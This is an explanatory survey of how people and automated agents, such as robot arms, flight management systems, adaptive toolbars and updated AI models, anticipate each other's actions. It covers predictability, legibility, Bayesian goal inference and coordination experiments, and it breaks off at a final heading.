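# Interpredictability, Predictability and Legibility of Automated Agents' Behavior

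## Basic ideas of joint work, intent and expectation

When people work with each other, or with a robot or computer program, each partner has to anticipate what the other will do. Interpredictability means that each partner can predict the other's actions well enough to coordinate. Psychologists have studied how people do this with each other, and roboticists now try to plan a machine's movements and actions so that the person beside it can tell what it will do next.

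A person and a robot arm are clearing a table after dinner. Two bottles are left, close together, and the robot's hand has started to move towards them. The person must now decide which one to leave to the robot. If both reach for the same bottle, one of them has to stop and start again. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses table-clearing as its running example, which can illustrate most of the basic terms.

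The work is a joint activity because the person and the robot intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets out both conditions and illustrates the second with two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms, which is not a duet. Similarly, if the person cleared the left half of the table and the robot cleared the right half, with neither reacting to the other, they would be working in parallel. The two bottles make the work joint because the person's choice of bottle determines which one is left for the robot.

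Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is, even between people. *Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) reviews that dispute and then describes a much less demanding starting point. To plan a joint action, a person needs an idea of the outcome, an idea of their own part, and some awareness that the outcome depends on another agent or force, which they need not identify. That agent or force can be a robot, even if it is undecided whether the robot has a mind. Roboticists use "intent" in an equally modest sense to mean what the agent is about to do or achieve, such as which bottle it will grasp.

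The person at the table is also an observer, someone who watches an agent and infers its goal or next actions. What the observer needs from the robot's movement depends on what they already know. Suppose the person has told the robot to take the right-hand bottle. They then expect its hand to go straight there. If it does, the robot's behavior is predictable, meaning that it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

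If nobody has assigned the bottles, the same straight reach is much less useful, because for much of the way it could end at either one. Swinging the hand out to the right would show sooner which bottle it is reaching for. Behavior is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and confidently. The wide swing is legible but less predictable, because a person who already knew the goal would not expect the detour.

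Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference between predictable and legible motion to a difference in handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, which is what anyone who knows them would expect, but they write more carefully in a letter that someone else has to read. In an uncluttered scene, the difference disappears. If there is only one bottle on the table, reaching straight for it is both expected and unmistakable. This may be why earlier roboticists tended to assume that a robot moving as expected would automatically make its intentions clear. Some authors still call motion legible only if it both reveals the goal and matches expectation.

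### From goal to action and from action to goal

Predictability and legibility rely on two inferences that run in opposite directions, which Csibra and Gergely (2007) named "goal-to-action" and "action-to-goal" in *'Obsessed with goals'*. In goal-to-action inference, someone who knows that a friend is making coffee can anticipate that the friend will fetch water, heat it and put coffee in a container. Predictable behavior matches what the observer anticipates. In action-to-goal inference, someone who sees the friend loading the coffee machine can infer that the friend is making coffee. Legible behavior lets the observer infer the goal quickly.

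In practice, people constantly switch between the two. If the friend reaches for the tea bags instead of the instant coffee, the onlooker drops "making coffee", guesses "making tea" instead, and forms new expectations.

Both inferences are harder than they feel, because a goal can be pursued through many different actions and the same action can serve different goals. The friend could begin making coffee by planting a coffee bush in the garden. Pouring water from a bottle into a cup might serve to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Csibra and Gergely point out that observers therefore need a further assumption, and they examine three candidates. Observers can assume that an action will have the same result as similar actions had before, which does not help with an unfamiliar action. They can ask what they would do themselves, which works to the extent that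 the other agent has a similar body and similar preferences. Or they can assume that the agent will act efficiently.

People expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means that the situation allows. This assumption, usually called the principle of rational action, is the one that transfers best to robots, because a robot arm may be unfamiliar to the observer and may have joints that no human arm has.

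The classic evidence comes from infants, in a line of work that began with *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) recounts that infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. Once the obstacle was gone, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took the straight path. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 24 twelve-month-olds, who looked at a needless detour for 17.3 seconds on average and at a direct approach for 10.0. Psychologists cited in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* still dispute what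 drives the longer looking.

The principle can fail when the observer does not know the constraints that determine which action is efficient. A person who does not know how far the robot's elbow bends may see a pointless loop when the arm is taking its shortest possible route.

### Bayes' rule with two bottles

Bayes' rule turns action-to-goal inference into arithmetic. Write R for "the robot is going for the right-hand bottle", L for "the robot is going for the left-hand bottle", and m for the movement so far. Then

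P(R | m) = P(m | R) × P(R) / [P(m | R) × P(R) + P(m | L) × P(L)]

The probability of a goal given a movement is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all the goals being considered. The prior is how probable the goal seemed beforehand, and the likelihood is how probable the movement would be if that were the goal.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a person watches a robot reach for one of two bottles and initially considers both equally likely, so each has a prior of 0.5. The robot's hand then drifts to the right, a movement with probability 0.6 if it is reaching for the right-hand bottle and 0.2 if it is reaching for the left. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the right-hand bottle to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. With 75 percent as the new prior, a second, equally informative movement raises it to 90 percent.

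If the hand had come up the middle instead, the two likelihoods might have been 0.50 and 0.45. The answer would then be 53 percent, barely better than a coin toss. The likelihoods are similarly close when the bottles stand too close together.

People's judgments about others' goals resemble the results of Bayesian inference, even though people don't consciously do the calculation. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports three experiments in which people watched animated figures move through simple mazes towards possible goals. Across the experiments, people inferred a figure's goal while it moved, inferred it in retrospect, and predicted what the figure would do next. The paper compares their answers with models that assume a figure plans efficient routes to its goal, then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from its movements. It concludes that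 human goal inference is approximately rational in this sense, at least in mazes this simple.

### Noisy rationality

The likelihoods must allow for slightly inefficient routes because, as Dragan and Srinivasa argue, observers would hardly be surprised by a path that differs a little from the one they expected. A strict reading of the principle of rational action would give the most efficient route a probability of 1 and every other route a probability of 0. A hand that strayed slightly from both ideal routes would then be impossible under either goal, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

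The usual repair is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Costlier actions stay possible but become exponentially less likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Cost can be anything the agent should keep low, and the simplest choice is path length. The number β sets how strict the expectation is. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) explains that at β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever its cost, and that as β grows without limit the agent almost always picks the best one.

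If three ways of reaching a bottle have costs of 1, 2 and 4, their probabilities at β = 1 are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. At β = 3, the probability of the first rises to 95 percent and that of the third falls almost to zero.

This also explains where figures like 0.6 and 0.2 can come from. Suppose that drifting to the right adds 0.2 units of cost to a reach for the right-hand bottle and 1.3 units to a reach for the left-hand one. At β = 1, the 1.1-unit difference makes the drift about three times as probable under the right-hand goal (e^1.1 ≈ 3.0). That ratio is enough to apply Bayes' rule here.

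Researchers use the formula for two purposes. Dragan and Srinivasa use it to model what a human observer expects of a robot. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot uses it to infer which new task a person is walking towards.

The noisy-rationality formula is convenient, but it can mispredict people's choices. It derives from a choice rule by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which concerned clearly distinct options, whereas the possible paths of a hand differ only gradually. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. For another group, the grid had two extra routes on the right, close to the first one and equally short. Noisy rationality treats each of these as a separate option, so it predicted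 that only 23 percent would go left, but 41 percent did. They propose a correction that gives each route less weight the more it resembles the others, and its prediction of 47.5 percent was statistically compatible with what people chose.

The older model is still used. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests it for the deliberate part of human decision-making and mixes in a separate policy for habit.

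### Where the subject came from

These ideas come from psychology, human factors and robotics. The psychologist Herbert Clark treated conversation as something two people do jointly, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argued that all collective action depends on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. Around 2004, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, applied Clark's account to automation, and Klein and colleagues made interpredictability a requirement for coordination. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*, included "sufficient predictability" in their definition of joint activity. Roboticists drew instead on the infant studies and the psychology of action, and Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility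 and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined the two properties of motion mathematically. A more recent kind of partner is the language-model agent, a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and reading the results.

### Determinism, reliability and explanation

Predictability is easily confused with determinism. A deterministic agent always does the same thing under the same conditions, but an observer rarely knows those conditions in full. For example, a deterministic motion planner might send a robot's arm around the left of a vase on Monday and around the right on Tuesday because somebody moved the vase by a centimetre. A person at the table can't tell which way the arm will come. Conversely, an agent can act partly at random and still be predictable enough for its partner. A robot might choose randomly between two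 ways of gripping a bottle, which doesn't matter to a partner who only needs to know which bottle it will take.

Reliability is how often the agent succeeds. A robot can be reliable and still awkward to work with if it gets every bottle to the kitchen but in an order nobody can guess. A robot that drops every wet glass is unreliable, but its failures are very easy to anticipate, so its partner can carry the wet glasses instead.

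An explanation of someone's behavior can come too late to help. Csibra and Gergely describe a friend who pours fresh coffee from one cup into another, washes the first cup in cold water, pours the coffee back, washes the second cup, and repeats this several times. The steps seem senseless until the onlooker notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink, and so learns a new way to cool coffee. But an onlooker who needed to know halfway through which cup to leave alone would have had no basis for deciding.

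## Why coordination requires each partner to anticipate the other

In a relay race, the waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, because the team would lose time if she took it standing still. She has to decide when to start while her teammate is still several metres away, and the right moment depends on how fast he will cover that distance.

This handoff is one of Klein and colleagues' main examples of joint activity, and it illustrates their argument for interpredictability. What each person should do depends on what the other is about to do. Often one of them has to commit before the other has acted, so the plan has to rest on a prediction. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) put this premise most strongly in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, where they argue that people in highly interdependent work can plan their own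 actions only if they can accurately predict what others will do. Since each person has to predict the other, Klein and colleagues conclude that each has a responsibility to act predictably enough for the other to coordinate.

Partners' responsibility to help each other predict their actions comes from what Klein and colleagues, building on Clark's work, call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate. A goalkeeper would also like to forecast where the penalty taker will shoot, but the two have no such agreement, so the penalty taker doesn't owe the goalkeeper any help.

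The argument can also look circular, since each person's prediction depends on the other's. One way out is for both people to do the obvious thing. *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013) uses an example from Thomas Schelling, in which someone who forgot to agree with a friend on a meeting point in Berlin might wait at the Brandenburg Gate, because the friend would probably look there.

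### What has to be forecast

In a relay race, the waiting runner knows what her teammate will do, but she also needs to know when he will do it. Klein and colleagues therefore say that partners must estimate how much time and skill an action needs and how difficult it is. If her teammate looks tired and his form is ragged, she may start more slowly so that he can reach her sooner than planned.

Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), in *Prediction in Joint Action*, distinguish between predicting what a partner will do, when and where, and illustrate this with two people changing a bed. Each wants to know whether the other will start with the pillows or the blanket. They have to lift the blanket at the same moment or it may slip from someone's hands, and it helps if they take hold of opposite ends. Talking beforehand doesn't settle all of this. A football team can agree before a match on how it will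 try to score, but the striker still has to reach the ball within a window of a few hundred milliseconds.

Shared scripts, or routines that everyone involved knows, make it easier for partners to predict each other's actions. They also make inaction informative. Suppose the cooks in a restaurant always call out when they carry a hot pan behind someone. If nobody has called out, the cook at the stove can infer that it is safe to step back. The cook could not infer this from silence in a kitchen without that rule.

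This inference goes wrong when a partner is silent for some other reason. Klein and colleagues describe a speaker, Gary, whose colleague Dave was going to repeat Gary's talk in Vienna. Gary's assistant sent Dave the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, because she didn't know that "presentation" included them. Dave didn't ask for the handouts because he didn't know they existed. Gary assumed Dave had everything, and learned otherwise only because he dropped in on him the day before the trip.

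Gary mistakenly assumed that Dave saw the situation as he did. Klein and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable in many settings, but less powerful than imagining events from the other person's point of view. People do some of this without trying. In experiments that Sebanz and Knoblich describe, two people sat together and each responded to a ring of a different colour, shown in a picture with a pointing finger that was irrelevant to the task. People responded faster when the finger pointed towards them than towards their partner, as if they had the partner's half of the task in mind. The effect disappeared when they did their half alone, but persisted when the partners could not see each other. Sebanz and Knoblich also mention unpublished data in which people paid no attention to the other's task when a machine controlled the other's actions. If that holds more widely, people may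 anticipate a machine less readily than each other.

### The two-car convoy

Klein and colleagues illustrate the obligations of both sides with a story simplified from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so he can follow her car.

Suppose Alice and Bob never speak, and a third person merely tells Alice that Bob will be behind her. Bob isn't sure she has agreed. Each driver may then see clearly what the other car does but misinterpret it. When Alice turns down one side street after another, Bob may decide she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows his way and drive on without him.

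A direct agreement changes what the same turns mean. Bob can now assume that Alice is leading him somewhere and that she would signal before leaving the convoy. Alice has to slow down, stay behind traffic she would normally drive around, and pass up a shorter route because it is too complicated to follow. She accepts a worse journey so that Bob can predict her route. The story is an illustration, not evidence, but it shows that being predictable can make one partner's own task harder for the other's benefit.

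### How sure a partner needs to be

Klein and colleagues require only that people predict each other with "a reasonable degree of accuracy". How much accuracy is reasonable depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that acting early on a forecast saves s seconds if the forecast is right and costs c seconds if it is wrong, compared with waiting to see. If p is the probability that the forecast is right, acting early saves, on average,

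p × s − (1 − p) × c

seconds. This is greater than zero only when

p > c / (s + c)

When the person and the robot have two bottles left on the table, the person saves 2 seconds by reaching for the left-hand bottle straight away if the robot is going for the other one. If both reach for the same bottle, the person has to stop and start again, which loses 6 seconds. The threshold for the person's estimate that the robot will go right is then 6/8, or 75 percent. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the robot's first drift to the right raised that estimate to exactly 75 percent, so reaching at that point would gain nothing on average. After the second drift, at 90 percent, reaching would save an average of 1.2 seconds.

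If a wrong guess wasted only 1 second, any probability above one in three would be enough, but if it wasted 38 seconds because somebody had to sweep up broken glass, the person would need to be more than 95 percent sure.

The calculation also shows when a more predictable movement is worth extra time. Raising the partner's confidence from 75 to 90 percent saves the pair an average of 1.2 seconds, so a clearer movement that takes half a second longer still saves time overall. If the partner is already 98 percent sure, complete certainty would save only 0.16 seconds, less than the half-second the clearer movement adds.

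### Steadier timing

People change their timing to suit a partner. In *The Role of Predictability in Cooperative and Competitive Joint Action*, Glover and Dixon had pairs play the same game both as partners and as opponents. After a tone, the first player pressed a key, taking as long as they liked, and the second player then had to press another key as quickly as possible. The first player tried to help the second react quickly when they were cooperating and to slow the second down when they were competing, without being told how to do either.

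In the 32 pairs analysed, the first player's timing was more consistent in cooperation, with a standard deviation of 312 milliseconds, than in competition, where it was 2,575 milliseconds. Cooperating first players weren't just pressing as fast as they could, since they took more than a second on average. The second player took 199 milliseconds to react to a partner and 232 to react to an opponent.

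Glover and Dixon also estimated the chance that the press would come in the next millisecond, given that it had not come yet. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the typical chance was about 1 in 240 in cooperation and 1 in 1,700 in competition. This measure accounted for the second player's reaction times so well that knowing whether the pair was cooperating or competing explained nothing more.

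The second player might still have picked up some other hint, such as a twitch or a glance. To check, Glover and Dixon replaced the first player with a drawing of a finger on a screen, which pressed a button with the timings recorded in the first experiment. Sixty-four people reacted to it in 310 milliseconds with the cooperative timings and 346 with the competitive ones. This 36-millisecond difference is close to the 33 milliseconds found with real partners, so timing seems to explain most of the difference in that experiment.

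The game had no neutral version, so it can't show how much the cooperating players were steadying their behavior and how much the opponents were just being erratic. Earlier experiments by Cordula Vesper and others, reported in *Making oneself predictable* (2011), had a better baseline because participants did the task individually as well as in pairs. The pairs coordinated key presses, either at the same moment or in close succession. In all three experiments, participants' timing varied less when they worked together than alone, and the less it varied, the better they coordinated. The second relationship disappeared when two people did independent tasks side by side, so another person's presence alone can't explain it. However, the correlation doesn't prove that steadier timing caused the better coordination.

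### Exaggerated movements

Steady timing helps a partner predict when something will happen. People often exaggerate their movements to show which of several things will happen. Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, asked pairs to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, at either the top or the bottom. When only one of them, the leader, knew where to grasp it, the leader's hand travelled higher than usual on the way to the top and lower than usual on the way to the bottom. In the terms introduced earlier, the leader gave up some predictability to make the reach more legible.

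Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, explain such movements as a trade-off. Departing from the usual path makes a movement more effortful or awkward, but also makes the partner more likely to recognise the action. In their model, the leader weighs these effects and moves away from the path that would suggest the most likely alternative. The simulated reaches differed most from normal ones near the start, where the ordinary paths overlap, and returned to normal towards the end. The exaggeration needed also depended on the alternatives. A reach to the left needed a larger and longer detour when the alternative was a reach to the centre than when it was a reach to the far right.

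When Pezzulo and colleagues fitted the model to the bottle-grasping data, it reproduced the leaders' movements much better with signalling than without, and best when the amount of signalling could change during the reach. They suggest that leaders may stop exaggerating their movements once they notice that the follower has understood. That would agree with the calculation above, in which a signal is hardly worth sending to a partner who is already nearly certain. But a more flexible model will usually fit better, and leaders also have a simpler reason to stop exaggerating, since they have to grasp the bottle.

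Signals can take time as well as effort. In *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action*, people who wanted to help a partner identify a target key mainly dwelt on it for longer. Exaggerating a movement can also put the task at risk. Pezzulo and colleagues mention footballers who disguise a penalty kick and then miss the goal. A partner may also copy a movement that was only meant to inform. Sacheli and colleagues found that followers tended to imitate the leader even when they were supposed to do something different, which worsened the pair's performance.

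In *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) found that leaders' signals improved the pair's performance in subsequent rounds, and that leaders adjusted their signals according to how earlier rounds had gone. Taking an extra half-second to signal might therefore be worthwhile if the partners will work together for many rounds, even if it looks wasteful in a single round.

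### Where less anticipation is enough

How much forecasting a task needs depends partly on how tightly it couples people's actions. In Klein and colleagues' example from American football, the quarterback depends closely on the centre, who passes him the ball to start each play, while the two offensive tackles, who block at opposite ends of the line, depend on each other much less. Teams can also choose looser coupling. A relay team wouldn't split a 400-metre lap among 24 runners to keep their legs fresh, because each handoff takes time. Some teams also simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complex interactions.

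People can synchronize their movements through rhythm without deliberately predicting each other. Sebanz and Knoblich describe how people in rocking chairs tend to fall into the same rhythm, even when asked not to. But rhythm works best as an explanation when both people are repeating the same movement. It does little to explain how someone chooses between actions, such as which bottle to pick up.

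Fast feedback is a more general substitute. In the 2013 experiment by Vesper and colleagues, 24 students worked in pairs, each moving a cursor to a target and trying to arrive at the same time as their partner. In one condition, a cardboard screen hid the partner and their cursor, and only a tone announced the partner's arrival. In the other, partners could see each other. When the partner was hidden, people moved faster and less variably, and those who varied less were better synchronised, even after allowing for speed. When the partner was visible, people who varied less were no longer better synchronised. Pairs coordinated equally accurately in both conditions, although the researchers had expected them to do better when they could see each other.

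They then shuffled the data, matching each person's movements with the partner's movements from other rounds. This reduced synchrony more when the partners had been visible, which suggests that those pairs had been adjusting to each other round by round. The hidden pairs had relied more on a general policy of being quick and consistent.

Even so, feedback helps only if there is time to use it. Glover and Dixon's players had a cooperative partner and nothing to decide, and they still needed about a fifth of a second to press a key under their finger. Two people carrying a table slowly across a room can correct each other as they go, but a relay runner has to start accelerating before the baton arrives. The argument of Klein and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to tasks in which people must commit before they can see what their partner has done, and a wrong start is hard to undo.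 It also applies to slower work in which people can see their partner's movements but not the purpose behind them, as when Bob could see Alice's car the whole way but had to guess why it had turned.

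## How adaptive automation becomes hard to anticipate

A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 18 degrees is easy to anticipate. One that also uses the weather forecast, the price of electricity and the times people usually come home may save money, but its owner will sometimes wonder why the radiators are cold. In *Ten Challenges*, Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable might also make them less predictable. They add that the more a system adjusts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to work differently, because of the confusion that could follow.

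There is now good evidence, mostly from cockpits and from AI systems that advise people, that adaptation can make a machine harder to anticipate. It is much less clear whether a machine's adaptation also discourages people from adapting.

### What the user cannot see

The thermostat's owner can fail to anticipate its behavior for several reasons. It may respond to a hidden input, such as the weather forecast. Somebody may have pressed "away" last night and forgotten, leaving the thermostat in an unexpected mode, a setting that persists and changes how it responds. It may have learned from three weeks of late evenings to start heating later. Or the manufacturer may have replaced its program overnight.

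A patient owner could work out the thermostat's rule despite hidden inputs and modes, because the rule stays the same. Learning and updates change it, so what the owner worked out last month may now be wrong. These difficulties can arise without any randomness, but language-model agents add that too, since they can act differently when given the same task twice.

Suppose the robot that clears the table has to sort opaque bottles. A sensor in its wrist reads 0 for an empty bottle, which the robot puts in a crate on the left, and 1 for a full one, which it puts in the fridge on the right. Half the bottles are empty, but the person beside the robot can't tell which, so they can only guess which way the arm will swing, even though the sensor reading fully determines it.

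Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For two equally likely actions, the entropy is H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If a light on the robot's wrist shows the sensor reading, the person knows which action comes next and H falls to 0, although the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

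In the earlier example with two bottles, acting early was worthwhile only if the person was more than 75 percent sure of the robot's choice. With the same gains and losses, a person who can't see the sensor reading should wait, while someone who can see it can move at once and save 2 seconds per bottle.

A hidden bit can cause less than one bit of uncertainty. If nine in ten bottles were empty, the uncertainty without the light would be only 0.47 bits, and guessing "left" would usually be right. The uncertainty from several hidden bits can also add up. If three independent sensors, each equally likely to read 0 or 1, together selected one of eight actions, the person would face 3 bits of uncertainty.

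The light helps only people who know the rule. A newcomer who doesn't know which reading means "fridge" still faces 1 bit of uncertainty, at least until they have watched the robot put away a bottle. If an update then swapped the crate and the fridge, anyone who relied on the light would feel certain and be wrong every time, which is worse than knowing they have to guess.

### Surprises on the flight deck

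Airline pilots have dealt with hidden inputs and modes for decades. An airliner's flight management system can fly a route at the altitudes and speeds the pilots enter. The pilots choose among many modes, and the system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. In a 1989 report by Earl Wiener, about 55 percent of pilots with more than a year's experience on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them.

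To find out what these surprises were, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied described many incidents. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that pushed the airspeed out of its target range, and the system had switched to another mode. The rate could then change dramatically without any action by the crew.

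Old entries in the computer also caused trouble. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't correct the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level. By the time the crew worked out why, its airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. After they started the descent, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

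Another 54 reports concerned data that the system rejected. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use at the time, and they required different formats for the same entry. The message "Invalid Entry" didn't help pilots find the right format, and in some cases the resulting delay contributed to an aircraft missing its assigned altitude.

Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the counts show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. Sarter and Woods therefore also tested 20 pilots in a simulator, on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular service and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route.

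The pilots did much worse when asked about unusual situations. Sixteen of the 20 left out a necessary step when describing how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Two pilots said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would do this in a real emergency if they didn't understand why it was necessary. Only five pilots correctly predicted both mode indications that would appear during takeoff.

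Sarter and Woods attribute these difficulties to weak feedback from the displays and to gaps in pilots' understanding of how the modes work and interact. These correspond to the missing light and the unknown rule in the bottle example. Experience filled some of the gaps. When Sarter and Woods asked what would happen if the pilot chose too steep a climb, 9 of the 14 experienced pilots knew, but none of the six trainees did.

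### Toolbars that change their contents

A wrong expectation does much less harm in an office program. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, asked 23 people to find buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar contained copies of eight buttons, while the originals stayed in their usual menus.

The toolbar contained the needed button either 50 or 70 percent of the time. Its contents were also either predictable or unpredictable. The predictable version always held the eight most recently used buttons, while the unpredictable version changed at random to imitate an algorithm too complicated for users to follow.

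Raising the toolbar's accuracy cut the average time for a set of tasks from 197 to 177 seconds. Making it predictable had no significant effect on speed: the average was 188 seconds with the predictable version and 186 with the random one. Higher accuracy also increased how often people used the toolbar when it held the right button, from 71 to 86 percent of the time. Predictability had no significant effect on this either.

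Predictability raised people's sense of being in control from 3.73 to 4.73 on a seven-point scale. But accuracy mattered more than predictability for use and for some of the satisfaction ratings, although Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for both use and satisfaction.

This result is weaker evidence against the warning in *Ten Challenges* than it might seem, because a person who looked for a button on the toolbar and didn't find it lost only a glance and could still use the familiar menu. Eye-tracking of a smaller group suggests that predictability did prevent some of those wasted glances. People looked at the toolbar in vain 34 percent of the time when it was predictable and 41 percent when it was random.

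Moving the buttons themselves can be more disruptive. An earlier experiment, *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, included a design that placed a promoted button next to its original location. Some users liked this placement, but others complained that the interface was unstable. People worked faster with this design when its predictions were 70 percent accurate than when they were 30 percent accurate.

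### When a better adviser makes a worse team

After an update, what a user has correctly learned about a system may no longer be true. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its predictions for these patients, and may now make worse decisions.

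They tested this idea with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80 percent of the time. A player earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. Players could also compute the right answer themselves, which earned nothing. Players could not learn to judge the objects, but they could learn when to distrust Marvin, for instance whenever an object was both blue and square.

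After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, and their earnings improved. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

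The payoffs help explain why. A player who always knew when Marvin was right would earn 3.2 cents per object on average before the update and 3.4 cents afterwards. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update would earn that player only 15 cents more, while accepting a single wrong recommendation would cost 16 cents. With a smaller penalty for mistakes, players might have earned more with the more accurate Marvin despite the confusion.

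Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an update will cause this problem. If Marvin's score rises from 80 to 85 out of 100, the new version may have corrected five errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected all 20 old errors and made 15 new ones. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Compatibility is 100 percent in the first case and 81 percent (65/80) in the second.

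Ordinary training doesn't ensure high compatibility. To simulate updates, they trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data always performed better, but their compatibility with the earlier models was only 40 to 76 percent. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance, but further increases led to greater losses. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted this penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off between compatibility and performance by about 20 percent on average, and by up to 300 percent for some users.

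### Updates to language and image models

Newer models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open-weight language models on the same questions. When asked for the loudest animal, for example, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, "blue whale", but its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation between runs can't explain the change.

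On one set of programming tasks, the older models each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off extended reasoning, so the rates may be quite different for the strongest current systems.

Users can also gain from an update by changing what they do. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, had 1,893 people try to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image model. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer than those with the older DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they found that about half of the gain came from the better model and the rest from people writing different prompts for it.

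A third group used DALL-E 3 with its usual setup, in which GPT-4 automatically rewrites each prompt before it reaches the image model. This rewriting, which the participants didn't know about, erased 58 percent of the improvement. Hidden rewriting makes it harder to learn which words produce which picture, but the improvement may have shrunk simply because the rewritten prompts described the target less well.

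This experiment does not support the idea that people become reluctant to adapt, but each participant used only one model and did not experience an update. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyzed the chat logs of 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that a new model may prompt people to start exploring again. Sarter and Woods, however, found that pilots tended to stick to a few familiar ways of using the flight management system. People may be more willing to experiment when they know that something has changed and a failed attempt has minor consequences.

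Users often don't know what an update has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this "update opacity" and argues that it prolongs the period in which users rely on an outdated idea of the system. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found this complaint among people who use chatbots as companions. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up a third of the Reddit discussions it analysed. The reactions, not all of which were negative, show how much updates matter to these users, but not how well the users could predict a model's replies.

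### Showing what the machine will do

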